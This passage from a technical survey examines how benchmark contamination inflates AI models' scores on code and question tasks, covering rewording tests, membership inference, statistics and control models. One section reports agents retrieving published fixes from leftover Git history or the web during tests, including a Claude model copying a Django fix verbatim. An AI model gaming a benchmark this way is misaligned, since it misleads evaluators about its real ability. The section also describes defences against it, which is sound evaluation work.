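Neither trend is firmly established. Each model filled 2,000 blanks, which gives a margin of error of at least 4.4 points for the change, so chance could explain all three drops. A second set of papers and three other models gave larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points. The confidence interval for the rise is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all eight models answered the same questions. Most of the rise came from physics, where it averaged 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 in mathematics. If the later physics papers happened to produce easier questions, every model would have benefited. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include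 more trivial results.

The contrast between the formats is more informative, because the questions came from the same pool of papers. Someone who used only the fill-in-the-blank questions might have inferred contamination, but results on the model-written questions showed no sign of it.

### Rewording contest problems

The same effect appeared with code. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems released between May 2023 and March 2024. It changed the names, setting and test values but had to keep the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a visible drop on the original problems but no clear drop on the reworded ones.

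One explanation is that the models had memorised solutions tied to the original wording. Another is that rewording changed the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues told o4-mini to keep the difficulty the same and describe the changes as light, but a rewrite could still clarify a confusing problem or introduce a mistake. Changing the test values is especially risky because the expected answers must change too, and if o4-mini got one wrong, a correct program would fail.

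The scores on each side of the cutoff can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that before rewording, a model scores 60% on the older problems and 45% on the newer ones.

| Scores after rewording (older, newer) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 45%, 45% | The model had relied on recall for the older problems |
| 60%, 60% | Rewording made the newer problems easier |
| 30%, 30% | Rewording made both sets harder, or introduced errors, and may also have removed recall |

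The drop disappears in all three cases. A control model whose training ended before any of the problems appeared would make the test stronger. It could not have memorized the problems, so a change in its score after rewording would suggest that the rewording changed their difficulty.

A third experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. Rewording the questions shrank GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0 and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6. GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 to a rise of 2.8. Some of the drop probably remained because a model needs training data about an event to answer a question on it, however the question is worded. Questions about newly released libraries likewise require training data about those libraries.

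### Why no drop does not mean no contamination

To study the link between questions and training data, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They chose 40 papers that were definitely in the data and wrote one question of each kind about each paper. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, using influence functions, which estimate how the model's probability of giving the answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training.

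The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions (31 of 40) and in the top three for all of them. For the model-written questions, it ranked first for only 17.5% (7 of 40) and in the top three for 25%.

The sample is small, and the experiment did not measure a post-cutoff drop for OLMo 2. A strong link to the source is also unsurprising, because fill-in-the-blank questions contain most of the paper's abstract. But the experiment shows that a paper can be in the training data and have little detectable influence on the answer to a question about it.

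Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that contamination may be present even when scores don't drop. A model may have trained on the source without gaining much help with the particular question. The same could explain the flat results for Python classes.

To look for contamination, a tester should include a task close to the original text, such as restoring exact lines. A task scored by running tests is better for measuring how well a model programs, because recalling the wording matters less. Giving the model both tasks on the same functions helps to locate the cause of a drop on newer code. A drop only in exact matching would suggest that the model had memorised the wording of older code, although a change in coding style could also cause it.

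### Scores based on the model's probabilities

Some scores need no task at all. They use the probabilities that a model assigns to existing code, when its developer makes these available. The most common is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it.

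Suppose a model gives the four tokens of `return a + b` probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Their product is 0.0625, and the perplexity is 0.0625 to the power of −1/4, which is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it had memorised the line and given every token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would have been about 1.05.

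Low perplexity does not prove memorisation, because programming languages have strict grammar and a model can often predict tokens in code it has never seen. In Python, for example, `in` usually follows soon after `for`. Cao and colleagues found lower perplexity for Code-2023 than for older code that StarCoder was more likely to have seen.

Membership inference is the attempt to guess whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method flags any text with a perplexity below some threshold. Other methods try to correct for text that is easy to predict anyway:

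- Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%. It assumes that unseen text contains more surprises.
- The reference method subtracts the score that a smaller model gives the same text.
- The neighbour method compares the text with slightly altered copies.
- ReCaLL places some unseen code before the text and measures how much this changes the text's probability.

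Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods on eight open code models in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* Their test set, CodeSnitch, has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. The "seen" half comes from The Stack and from training data for DeepSeek-Coder, another code model. The "unseen" half comes from popular repositories created after 1 January 2024 and from later changes to existing projects. For the unseen half, the researchers favoured functions that used newly introduced library interfaces, since these were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

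On Python, perplexity had an average AUC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Min-K% did no better. Li and colleagues think this is because a new variable name is hard to predict whether or not the model has seen the function. ReCaLL did best, with an AUC of 0.80. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen functions, it caught only 28% of the seen ones.

These results may partly reflect the date of the code rather than its presence in the training data. ReCaLL's unseen examples came from the same period as the unseen test functions and shared more short token sequences with them than with the seen functions. Perplexity worked best on the two CodeLlama models, although Li and colleagues could not confirm that these were trained on the "seen" code. They may well have been trained on much of it, but differences between old and new code could also explain the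 result.

### Later code makes membership inference look better

Li and colleagues then changed only the age of the unseen functions, keeping the models and a sample of 600 seen functions fixed. The later sets came from the second half of 2025 (with some repositories from as early as May) and from January to July 2026. The figures are average AUCs.

| Method | Original unseen code | Late 2025 | 2026 |
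|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.578 | 0.629 | 0.738 |
| Min-K%, lowest 30% | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.737 |
| Min-K%++, lowest 30% | 0.585 | 0.666 | 0.756 |
| Reference model | 0.590 | 0.566 | 0.542 |
| Neighbour | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.564 |
| ReCaLL | 0.786 | 0.679 | 0.730 |

Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% that adjusts for how predictable each token is. It overtook ReCaLL on the 2026 code.

The models had not changed, so perplexity cannot have become better at detecting their training data. The likely reason is drift. Newer code uses less familiar interfaces and names, so it is harder to predict and easier to tell apart from the old functions. The reference and neighbour methods avoid much of this effect because they compare two scores that both tend to fall on new code, but they did little better than guessing.

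A tester who finds higher perplexity after the cutoff therefore cannot attribute the whole difference to memorisation. The tester can check for drift by comparing two sets of unseen code from different years. If their perplexities differ as much as those of the seen and unseen sets, drift alone could account for the result.

Rewriting the code can also distort these scores. For StarCoder2-7B, renaming variables in only the seen functions lowered the AUC of Min-K% from 0.604 to 0.539. When Li and colleagues renamed variables in both the seen and unseen functions, results stayed fairly stable for the methods that use token probabilities directly. Rewriting, like removing copied code, should apply equally to the older and newer functions.

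### Looking up answers during the test

A model with web access can read material newer than its training cutoff during a test. If programmers fixed a bug in August and the test takes place in November, the fix is probably online, and a model with a June cutoff can find it. *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes that coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code increasingly offer web search or page retrieval.

The test environment may even contain the answer. A bug-repair task usually starts from the version of a project just before the fix, but the folder may still hold the project's later Git history. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on a bug in Django, searched the history, found the published fix and submitted an identical change, including the explanatory comment.

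Later history can add several points to a score. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that later history in the public environments for SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of bug-fixing tasks, raised pass@1 by up to 6.9 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the later history. No model gained from the removal, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small losses could be chance, but an eight-point loss is 24 tasks.

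In that test set, the setup code removed later commits from the Python projects but not from those in other languages. Disconnecting the projects from GitHub did not help, because the commits were already on the test machine. Models could find the matching fix using the pull request number in the task description.

Looking up answers can also hide a post-cutoff drop. Suppose a model solves 60% of the older tasks and 45% of the newer ones unaided, then finds the answers to a third of the tasks it would have failed in each group. Its scores rise to 73.3% and 63.3%, both overstating its unaided ability, and the drop shrinks from 15 points to 10.

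*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a strict policy that barred models from fetching web pages or using `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's history. If the testing software could not block the commands, the researchers searched the record of each run and counted any success that had used them as a failure. One drawback is that models cannot open the pages or images that some bug reports link to.

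Deleting the later commits is better than banning the commands, because programmers often have good reasons to consult a project's earlier history. The tester should also block downloads of later releases of the same project, which may contain the fix, and save pre-fix copies of any linked pages the task needs. Reading the records of successful runs is still worthwhile, since a model may find a route to the answer that the tester missed.

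## Measuring the drop after the cutoff

A six-point drop is less likely to be chance when each group contains more functions or bugs. The tester therefore needs a margin of error for the drop, and then a comparison that separates the effect of exposure to the test code during training from other causes.

### The drop and its standard error

If a model passes a share p₁ of n₁ older functions and a share p₂ of n₂ newer ones, the drop is p₁ − p₂ and its standard error is

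SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With two cohorts of 384 functions each and scores of 60% and 45%, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point drop therefore runs from 8 to 22 points. If the measured drop were six points, the interval would run from about −1 to 13, and there might be no real drop.

Dividing the drop by its standard error gives z. If the real drop were zero, z would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result significant. Here z is 4.2 for the 15-point drop and 1.7 for the 6-point one.

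A real drop equal to the margin of error would be statistically significant only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured drop as to raise it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the real drop must be about 2.8 standard errors. Zhang and Stadie (2026) use the same multiple in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* to work out what their tests could have missed. The table assumes scores near 50%, where the standard error is largest.

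| Functions in each cohort | Margin of error on the drop | Real drop needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±22 points | 31 points |
| 100 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 384 | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 768 | ±5 points | 7 points |
| 1,568 | ±3.5 points | 5 points |

### Functions from the same repository

Like the sample-size formula, this one treats functions as independent. A clustered standard error allows for functions that share a repository. If sᵢ is 1 when the model passes function i and 0 when it fails, and p is the cohort's score, the squared standard error of that score is

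SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over repositories (Σ over functions in the repository (sᵢ − p))²

The formula adds up the deviations within each repository before squaring them. If the model scores 50% on a cohort and passes all four functions from one repository, their deviations add up to 2, and the repository contributes 4 to the sum. If the functions were treated as independent, each deviation would be squared separately, and the repository would contribute only 1. If every repository had four functions and the model passed either all or none of them, the standard error would double, and the margin on the drop would grow from 7 to 14 points.

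Repeated attempts at the same task create the same problem. Ten attempts at each of 384 functions give 3,840 results from only 384 functions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling.

If no repository appears in both cohorts, the tester can calculate a clustered standard error for each score and take the square root of the sum of their squares to get the standard error of the drop. Otherwise, a bootstrap is easier. The tester draws whole repositories at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then recalculates the drop. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

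### Linux crashes before and after January 2025

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, measured a drop on Linux kernel bugs. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, takes its bugs from Syzbot, an automated system that feeds the kernel unusual inputs and reports the ones that crash it. The first release has 534 bugs that developers fixed between June 2024 and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's published knowledge cutoff is January 2025, so the researchers split the bugs into those fixed by the end of that month and those fixed later.

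The model worked on each bug through mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that let it run commands, and could test its changes on a real kernel. A patch counted as resolving the crash if the input that had triggered it did not trigger it again in 25 runs. A patch counted as equivalent to the developer's fix if it also had the same structure and logic, apart from details such as variable names. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged equivalence by a majority of nine votes.

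An appendix to the paper gives 218 bugs before the cutoff and 316 after it, and the paper's percentages match these counts. For example, 171 of 218 is 78.44% and 228 of 316 is 72.15%. The intervals below are calculated from these counts.

| Result | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Drop (95% interval) | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash resolved, one attempt | 171 (78.4%) | 228 (72.2%) | 6.3 points (−1.1 to 13.7) | 9% |
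| Crash resolved within ten attempts | 201 (92.2%) | 281 (88.9%) | 3.3 points (−1.7 to 8.2) | 4% |
| Equivalent patch, one attempt | 34 (15.6%) | 41 (13.0%) | 2.6 points (−3.5 to 8.7) | 20% |
| Equivalent patch within ten attempts | 72 (33.0%) | 83 (26.3%) | 6.8 points (−1.1 to 14.7) | 26% |

The paper's summary reports that agents did "up to 25%" better on bugs from before the cutoff. This is the relative gain in the last row, where 33.03 is 25.7% more than 26.27, a difference of 6.8 percentage points. The drop in resolved crashes on one attempt is almost as large in points, but it is much smaller in relative terms because most attempts resolved the crash, while few produced an equivalent patch.

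Every interval in the table includes zero, although Huang and colleagues call the advantage significant. For crashes resolved on one attempt, the standard error is 3.8 points and z is 1.7. If the real drop were zero, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time.

Averaging over ten attempts gives similar scores of 77.84% and 72.85%. The z value would be 4.2 if all 5,340 attempts were independent and 1.3 if a bug's ten attempts always had the same outcome. The real value lies between these, and calculating it would require the results for each bug.

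Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 67.85% of crashes from before the cutoff and 61.81% of those from after it, averaged over three attempts. This second drop adds less evidence than it seems to, because both models were tested on the same bugs and have the same published cutoff. If the later bugs happened to be harder, both scores would fall.

The two sets of bugs look fairly similar. Only 6% of the earlier bugs were in parts of the kernel absent from the later set, and 15% of the later bugs were in parts absent from the earlier set. Fixes of one to five lines made up 42% of the earlier set and 47% of the later one. These checks leave out much of what makes a crash hard to fix.

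The judge's errors could also affect the result for equivalent patches. Compared with human verdicts on 79 patches, it missed 5 of the 25 equivalent ones and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 54. If its error rates are the same in both periods, the measured gap will be about a quarter smaller than the real one.

With this many bugs, the real drop in resolved crashes would have to be about 10.5 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Live-kBench collects new bugs every week, but if the older set stays at 218 bugs, even an unlimited supply of newer ones would lower the detectable drop only to about 7.8 points. To detect a smaller drop as reliably, the researchers would also need more bugs from before the cutoff.

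### Does popularity on GitHub help only before the cutoff?

Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of exposure than a lower score after the cutoff. If a model learned solutions from public repositories, it should do better on problems that appear there often, but only on those released before the cutoff, because the model cannot have seen repositories that include later ones.

In 2023 they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 8,116 problems from Codeforces and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. They then fitted a regression of this form:

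log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × log(GitHub count)

Here p is the chance that the model's program passes one of the problem's test cases, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The regression estimates a, b and c separately for problems from before and after September 2021. It includes difficulty because people may post more solutions to easy problems, which models also tend to solve.

They report c as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of passing change when the log of the count rises by one. A ratio of 1 means popularity makes no difference.

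| Model | Before cutoff (6,738 problems) | After cutoff (1,378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

For GPT-4, the association is modest before the cutoff and disappears after it. If the logs are natural, a pre-cutoff problem with 100 mentions instead of one has 1.22 times the odds of passing, which would raise a 50% pass rate to about 55%.

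The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's association is significant before the cutoff and not after, but that alone does not show that it changed. Comparing the coefficients before and after the cutoff directly gives a z of about 1.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.7 for GPT-4. In the later version of their study, Roberts and colleagues also note that GPT-4 is the only model whose intervals do not overlap.

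Even GPT-4's result is probably less certain than it looks. The regression counts each test case as a separate trial, and some problems have more than 500 test cases. A program with a basic mistake will fail many of them together, so the intervals are likely too narrow. If the real standard errors were three times as large, GPT-4's z would fall from 5.7 to 1.9.

The GitHub counts may also be less informative for newer problems. The researchers collected them in July 2023, so a problem from 2015 had eight years to appear in repositories, while one from May 2023 had two months. If the newer counts are mostly low and noisy, the association would weaken even without a change in exposure.

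They also gave the models only each problem's number and asked for its title. How often a problem was mentioned on GitHub made no difference, either before or after the cutoff. If the models had memorised the repositories' text, more mentions should have helped here too.

They tried the same method on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by programming. GPT-4's odds ratio was 1.478 for puzzles from before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the later puzzles, so the data could not show whether popularity mattered for those.

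### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Another approach is to subtract the drop of a control model that could not have trained on either set of code. The result also has a margin of error. In the invented example below, Model A is the control, and both models attempt 384 functions from 2025 and 384 from 2026.

| | Code from 2025 | Code from 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff December 2024 | 48% | 44% | 4 points |
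| Model B, cutoff December 2025 | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

Subtracting Model A's four-point drop from Model B's leaves eight points that exposure could explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The comparison is between the drops, so it does not matter that Model B is better overall.

The eight points come from four scores, each with its own error. If those errors were independent, the margin would be about ±10 points. But both models attempted the same functions, and a function that is hard for one is often hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to ±7, so the interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The tester gets this smaller margin only by comparing the models function by function before averaging.

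Zhang and Stadie show one way that the two drops can differ without any exposure. A model has more information about the months just before its cutoff than about later ones, even if the test was not in its training data. They had five leading models forecast events whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, although they could not have memorised the answers. This extra information could account for some of Model B's eight points.

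The control should therefore respond to newer material much as the model under test does. Zhang and Stadie matched models on questions that neither could have seen and chose GPT-5 as the control for Qwen3.5-35B. With that control, Qwen3.5-35B showed no significant sign of memorisation. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate of memorisation rose. A weak control's score can't fall much on newer questions, which makes the other model's drop look suspicious.

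Suitable controls can be hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) looked at 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a cutoff at or after the release date, so none could serve as a control. A larger set of 69 models included a few with early enough cutoffs, but they were old and weak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on the averaging method. The only stable estimate came from a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where the models on either side overlapped in ability.

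### A break at each model's own cutoff

If each model's scores fell at its own training cutoff, that would suggest the model had seen the earlier problems in training, rather than that the later problems were harder. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 612 contest problems published between May 2023 and August 2024. It dated each problem by its contest, generated ten solutions per problem and plotted pass@1 for successive two-month windows. If a developer had not stated a cutoff, it used the model's release date.

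The score of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, the month before its release. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after October or November 2023, close to its stated cutoff. Codestral, Mistral's code model, scored 36.5% on problems from up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no clear change. The paper lists "Claude-3S" both among the models whose scores dropped and among those whose scores did not. The drop came in April 2024, which matches the cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the label probably covers two different models.

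The separate dates favour exposure over drift as the explanation, and so does the finding that rewording the problems removed the visible drop for GPT-4o. The models' scores on problems from another contest site, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable, so the drop did not extend to all recent problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that the training data contained LeetCode problems in particular.

Each two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a measured difference between two windows could be off by as much as 22 points. The unadapted version of DeepSeek's model fell from about 60% in May 2023 to about zero in September, a drop far too large to be chance. Many of the smaller changes could be noise.

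Zhang and Stadie later tested the dates formally on an enlarged set of 1,055 problems. For each date in the table, they took problems from up to 160 days on either side and measured how much a model's advantage over a group of newer models shrank from the earlier problems to the later ones. The newer models had cutoffs in 2025, so they may have seen problems on both sides of each date. They can still serve as a control because their exposure should not change abruptly in 2023 or 2024. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means a larger advantage on the older problems.

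| Date tested | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+9.0** | +1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **+9.5** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

Only the two figures in bold are significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.017), and each falls at the model's own cutoff. Claude's +12.8 in December is larger but very uncertain, because the problems run out before the end of the window. The +6.9 in May is unsurprising because that window shares most of its problems with April's. These results are some of the best evidence that exposure raised scores on dated programming problems, but they cover two models from 2024.

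The method assumes that a model's ability on code it has not seen changes gradually with the code's date, while exposure during training stops suddenly at the cutoff. In practice, exposure may decline gradually before the cutoff, because the training data contain less about the last few months. That would make the drop smaller, so a small drop does not rule out contamination.

To check the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same documents about dated forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. At the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the copy trained with the outcomes and 0.012 for the other, on a scale based on squared forecasting error. The method detected the planted exposure but overstated its benefit, which actually averaged 0.024 per exposed question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the exposed copy learned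 to favour "no", which lowered its scores on later questions and widened the jump.

The choice of control also changed a result for GPT-5.5, a newer model. On forecasting questions, it showed no significant jump at its December 2025 cutoff when the controls were models from other companies, but it did when the controls were forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known.

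### Questions about repositories

Alebachew and colleagues found statistically significant drops of about one point out of ten on questions about repositories for two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p = 0.0009) and GPT-4o (p = 0.0024).

The 482 questions came from only 49 repositories, about ten from each. Questions about the same repository may be similar in difficulty, so the analysis should account for clustering. Alebachew and colleagues did this when they compared different ways of answering the same question, using a model with a separate baseline for each repository. They do not name the test that produced the two p-values for the cutoff comparison, which has different questions on each side. If that test ignored clustering, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

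The cutoffs used were 20 April 2024 for Claude and 1 June 2024 for GPT-4o. These are only six weeks apart, so almost the same questions counted as new for both models. If questions became harder after the spring of 2024, both scores would have fallen. A third model with a cutoff in early 2025 would have helped show whether they had, because most of the later questions would have come before its cutoff.

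The later questions also had less time to receive an answer. The collection ends on 3 April 2025 and includes only questions with an accepted answer, so a question from March 2025 had to get one within weeks. This may have favoured easy questions, in which case the real drop would be larger than the measured one.

### A date split compared with private code

Private code doesn't need to be dated, because a model's developer cannot collect code that was never public. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tried both a date split and private code on the same task. They gave five models the Java files programmers had changed to fix a security hole and asked which methods (the functions inside a class) needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one method from the real fix.

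The public set had 100 security holes from open-source projects. The date split compared 81 that entered the public vulnerability catalogue before 2023 with 19 that entered it later. The private set had 35 security holes from Teamscale, a commercial software-quality checker. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by a point from the difference between the scores shown.

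| Model | Before 2023 | From 2023 | Drop | All public | Private | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 48 | 11 | 57 | 28 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52 | 46 | 5 | 51 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 56 | 18 | 71 | 51 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52 | 47 | 5 | 51 | 32 | 19 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 44 | 26 | 65 | 40 | 25 |

For three of the five models, the date split showed no significant difference on any measure. Dozono and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suggest that a knowledge cutoff may reduce contamination without removing it. They note that the vulnerable code could be much older than its catalogue entry, and that programmers increasingly write new code with language models, which may make that code more familiar to the models.

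The unclear result has simpler explanations. With only 19 newer entries, the difference in the share of holes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found has a margin of error of about ±24 percentage points. The split date is also too early. All but one of the newer entries date from 2023, and the models' stated cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024, so the models could have seen many of those entries and their fixes. The comparison therefore shows little about how well a temporal split works.

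Four of the five models had larger drops on the private code, and four had a significant drop on at least one measure. But all 35 private cases come from one system, Teamscale, which is an extreme case of clustering. Adding more cases from Teamscale would make the estimate of performance on that system more precise, but wouldn't show whether other private code is equally hard. The private set also had a larger share of access control faults, 71% compared with 46% in the public set. GPT-4o's F1 fell by 36 points on those faults but rose by 3 on the other type, injection flaws, for which there were only ten private cases.

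Private code could also help explain a drop on public code. Teamscale has more than ten years of history, and none of its code was ever public. If a model did worse on Teamscale's newer security holes than on its older ones, exposure could not be the reason. A tester could subtract that drop from the drop on public code if both kinds of code had changed in similar ways.

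## When models do as well or better on newer code

Some temporal splits show no drop. When Cao and colleagues tested eight code models on Python functions from 2018 to 2023, seven scored higher on functions from 2023 than on those from 2022. All eight got their best score, or came within a fraction of a point of it, on functions from after October 2023. These scores suggest that newer code can be easier for a model that has never seen it. They do not support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that testing on recent code may do little to reduce contamination.

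### Eight models on last-line completion

The models had to restore the last line of each function. The table gives pass@1 in percent, and the change from 2021 to 2023 in percentage points. StarChat and WizardCoder are based on StarCoder, so they share its cutoff for repository code. Cao and colleagues give two conflicting dates each for GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2.

| Model | Cutoff for repository code | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | After October 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
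|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May or September 2021 | 31.8 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 37.5 | +2.3 |
| StarCoder | March 2022 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 | +4.7 |
| StarChat | March 2022 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 41.9 | +0.8 |
| WizardCoder | March 2022 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | +0.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | April 2023 | 53.4 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 | −2.9 |
| CodeLlama | By July 2023 | 38.5 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 43.2 | −0.5 |
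| Phind-CodeLlama | August 2023 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 46.4 | −5.5 |
| ChatGLM2 | May 2022 or October 2023 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 27.3 | +1.3 |

In the paper's table, Copilot, CodeLlama and Phind scored higher on Code-2021 than on Code-2023, and ChatGLM2 scored higher on Code-2019 and Code-2020 (24.2% on both). This contradicts the paper's text, which says that every model did better on Code-2023 than on the earlier cohorts. When the models had five attempts at each function, only StarCoder, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 did best on Code-2023.

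Most of the differences between years could also be due to chance. With 384 functions per cohort, a year-to-year change has a margin of error of just under seven points. StarCoder's 6.8-point rise between 2022 and 2023, the largest of any model, barely exceeds that margin. Agreement between the models is only weak evidence that the changes are real, because all eight attempted the same functions.

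The result for code from after October 2023 is firmer. All eight models scored higher on it than on any cohort from 2018 to 2022, and each scored 4 to 7 points above its own average for those five years. Five of the eight increases exceed the margin of error, which is about five points here because the average rests on 1,920 functions. But all eight models were again tested on a single sample, so their results are not independent.

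If contamination had raised scores, GPT-3.5, StarCoder, StarChat and WizardCoder should have done worse on the 2023 code than on the 2021 code, because they could have trained on code from 2021 but not on repository code from 2023. Copilot, CodeLlama and Phind could have trained on some of the 2023 code as well, so their scores should have fallen less. Instead, the first four models gained two points on average and the other three lost three points. Differences of this size could easily be chance, so they do not show that exposure lowers scores, but they give no sign that it raised them.

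GPT-3.5 can also serve as a control, because its training data ended before 2022. Its score rose by 9.4 points from Code-2022 to the sample from after October 2023, neither of which it had seen. Copilot, CodeLlama and Phind could have trained on the code from 2022 but not on the later sample, so if exposure helped them, their scores should have risen less than GPT-3.5's. They rose by 11.2, 9.6 and 7.6 points, an average of 9.5. The uncertainty is again several points, so exposure may still have had a modest effect. But most of the rise must come from something else that made the newer sample easier to complete.

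### Was the newer code written by AI?

Cao and colleagues suspect that models do as well or better on newer code because some of it was written with AI coding assistants. If a programmer publishes code that Copilot suggested, other models may predict it easily because they were trained on data similar to Copilot's. In support, the researchers cite a GitHub report that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of code in popular languages such as Python.

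That figure comes from GitHub's (2022) announcement of Copilot's general release, which applied it only to "files where it's enabled". A week earlier, GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, had put the share in such files at "up to 35% to 40%". CIO Dive reported that he attributed this to telemetry, the usage data that Copilot sends back to the company. The figure therefore covers files that people edited with Copilot, published or not, rather than all code on GitHub. Eight months later, GitHub (2023) gave a lower figure for June 2022, 27% of developers' code, and said that the share had since reached 46%. These figures also appear to describe Copilot users.

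Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate for public code in *Who is using AI to code?* They examined over 30 million Python commits on GitHub by 160,097 programmers, and estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. The US share was about 5% in 2022, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the research. The 2024 share was lower in other countries, for example 23% in Germany and 12% in China.

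The estimate depends on a classifier. As the 2025 preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* explains, the researchers trained it on human-written functions and on AI-written versions of them. To make each version, one language model described the original function and another wrote new code from the description. The classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the researchers corrected its raw figures with this formula:

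AI share = (D − F) / (T − F)

D is the share of all functions in a sample that the classifier flags, T is the share of AI-written functions it flags, and F is the share of human-written functions it flags by mistake. If D is 32%, T is 90%, and F is 8%, the estimated AI share is (32 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 29%.

Most of the human-written examples probably date from 2018. This is a weakness because, if programmers' style has changed since then, the classifier may mislabel more of their recent code as AI-written. In the example, raising F to 15% would reduce the estimated share to 23%. The researchers tested the classifier on functions from the same collection they trained it on, so its high accuracy there (an AUC of 0.96) does not show how well it works on newer human code.

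Even if these estimates are right, AI-written code would have to be much easier to complete than other code to explain the scores. StarCoder's score rose from 29.4% on Code-2021 to 34.1% on Code-2023. Suppose it still completed 29.4% of the human-written functions in 2023. If AI wrote 10% of the sample, StarCoder would have had to complete 76% of the AI-written functions to produce the rise. At 20%, it would have needed to complete 53%. At 5%, even completing all of them would not have been enough. The US share in 2023 was probably between 5% and 29%, so AI-written code may have contributed to the rise but is unlikely to account for all of it.

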